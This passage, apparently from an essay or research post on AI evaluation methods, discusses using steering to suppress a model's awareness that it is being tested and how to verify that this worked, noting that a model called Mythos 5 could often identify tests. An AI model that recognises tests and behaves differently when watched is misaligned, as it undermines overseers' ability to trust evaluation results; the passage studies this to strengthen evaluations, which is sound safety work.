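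Researchers can also try to make a test more like a blinded trial by suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with steering. The behavioural result is then only as reliable as the evidence that steering reduced this awareness. Researchers can check that separately, because Mythos 5 could often identify tests when asked. If steering works, the steered model should be much worse at telling tests from real use, while its other abilities stay about the same. Claiming that steering reduced awareness requires far less knowledge of the mechanism than claiming that the model is honest, and an ordinary experiment would show if the claim were wrong.
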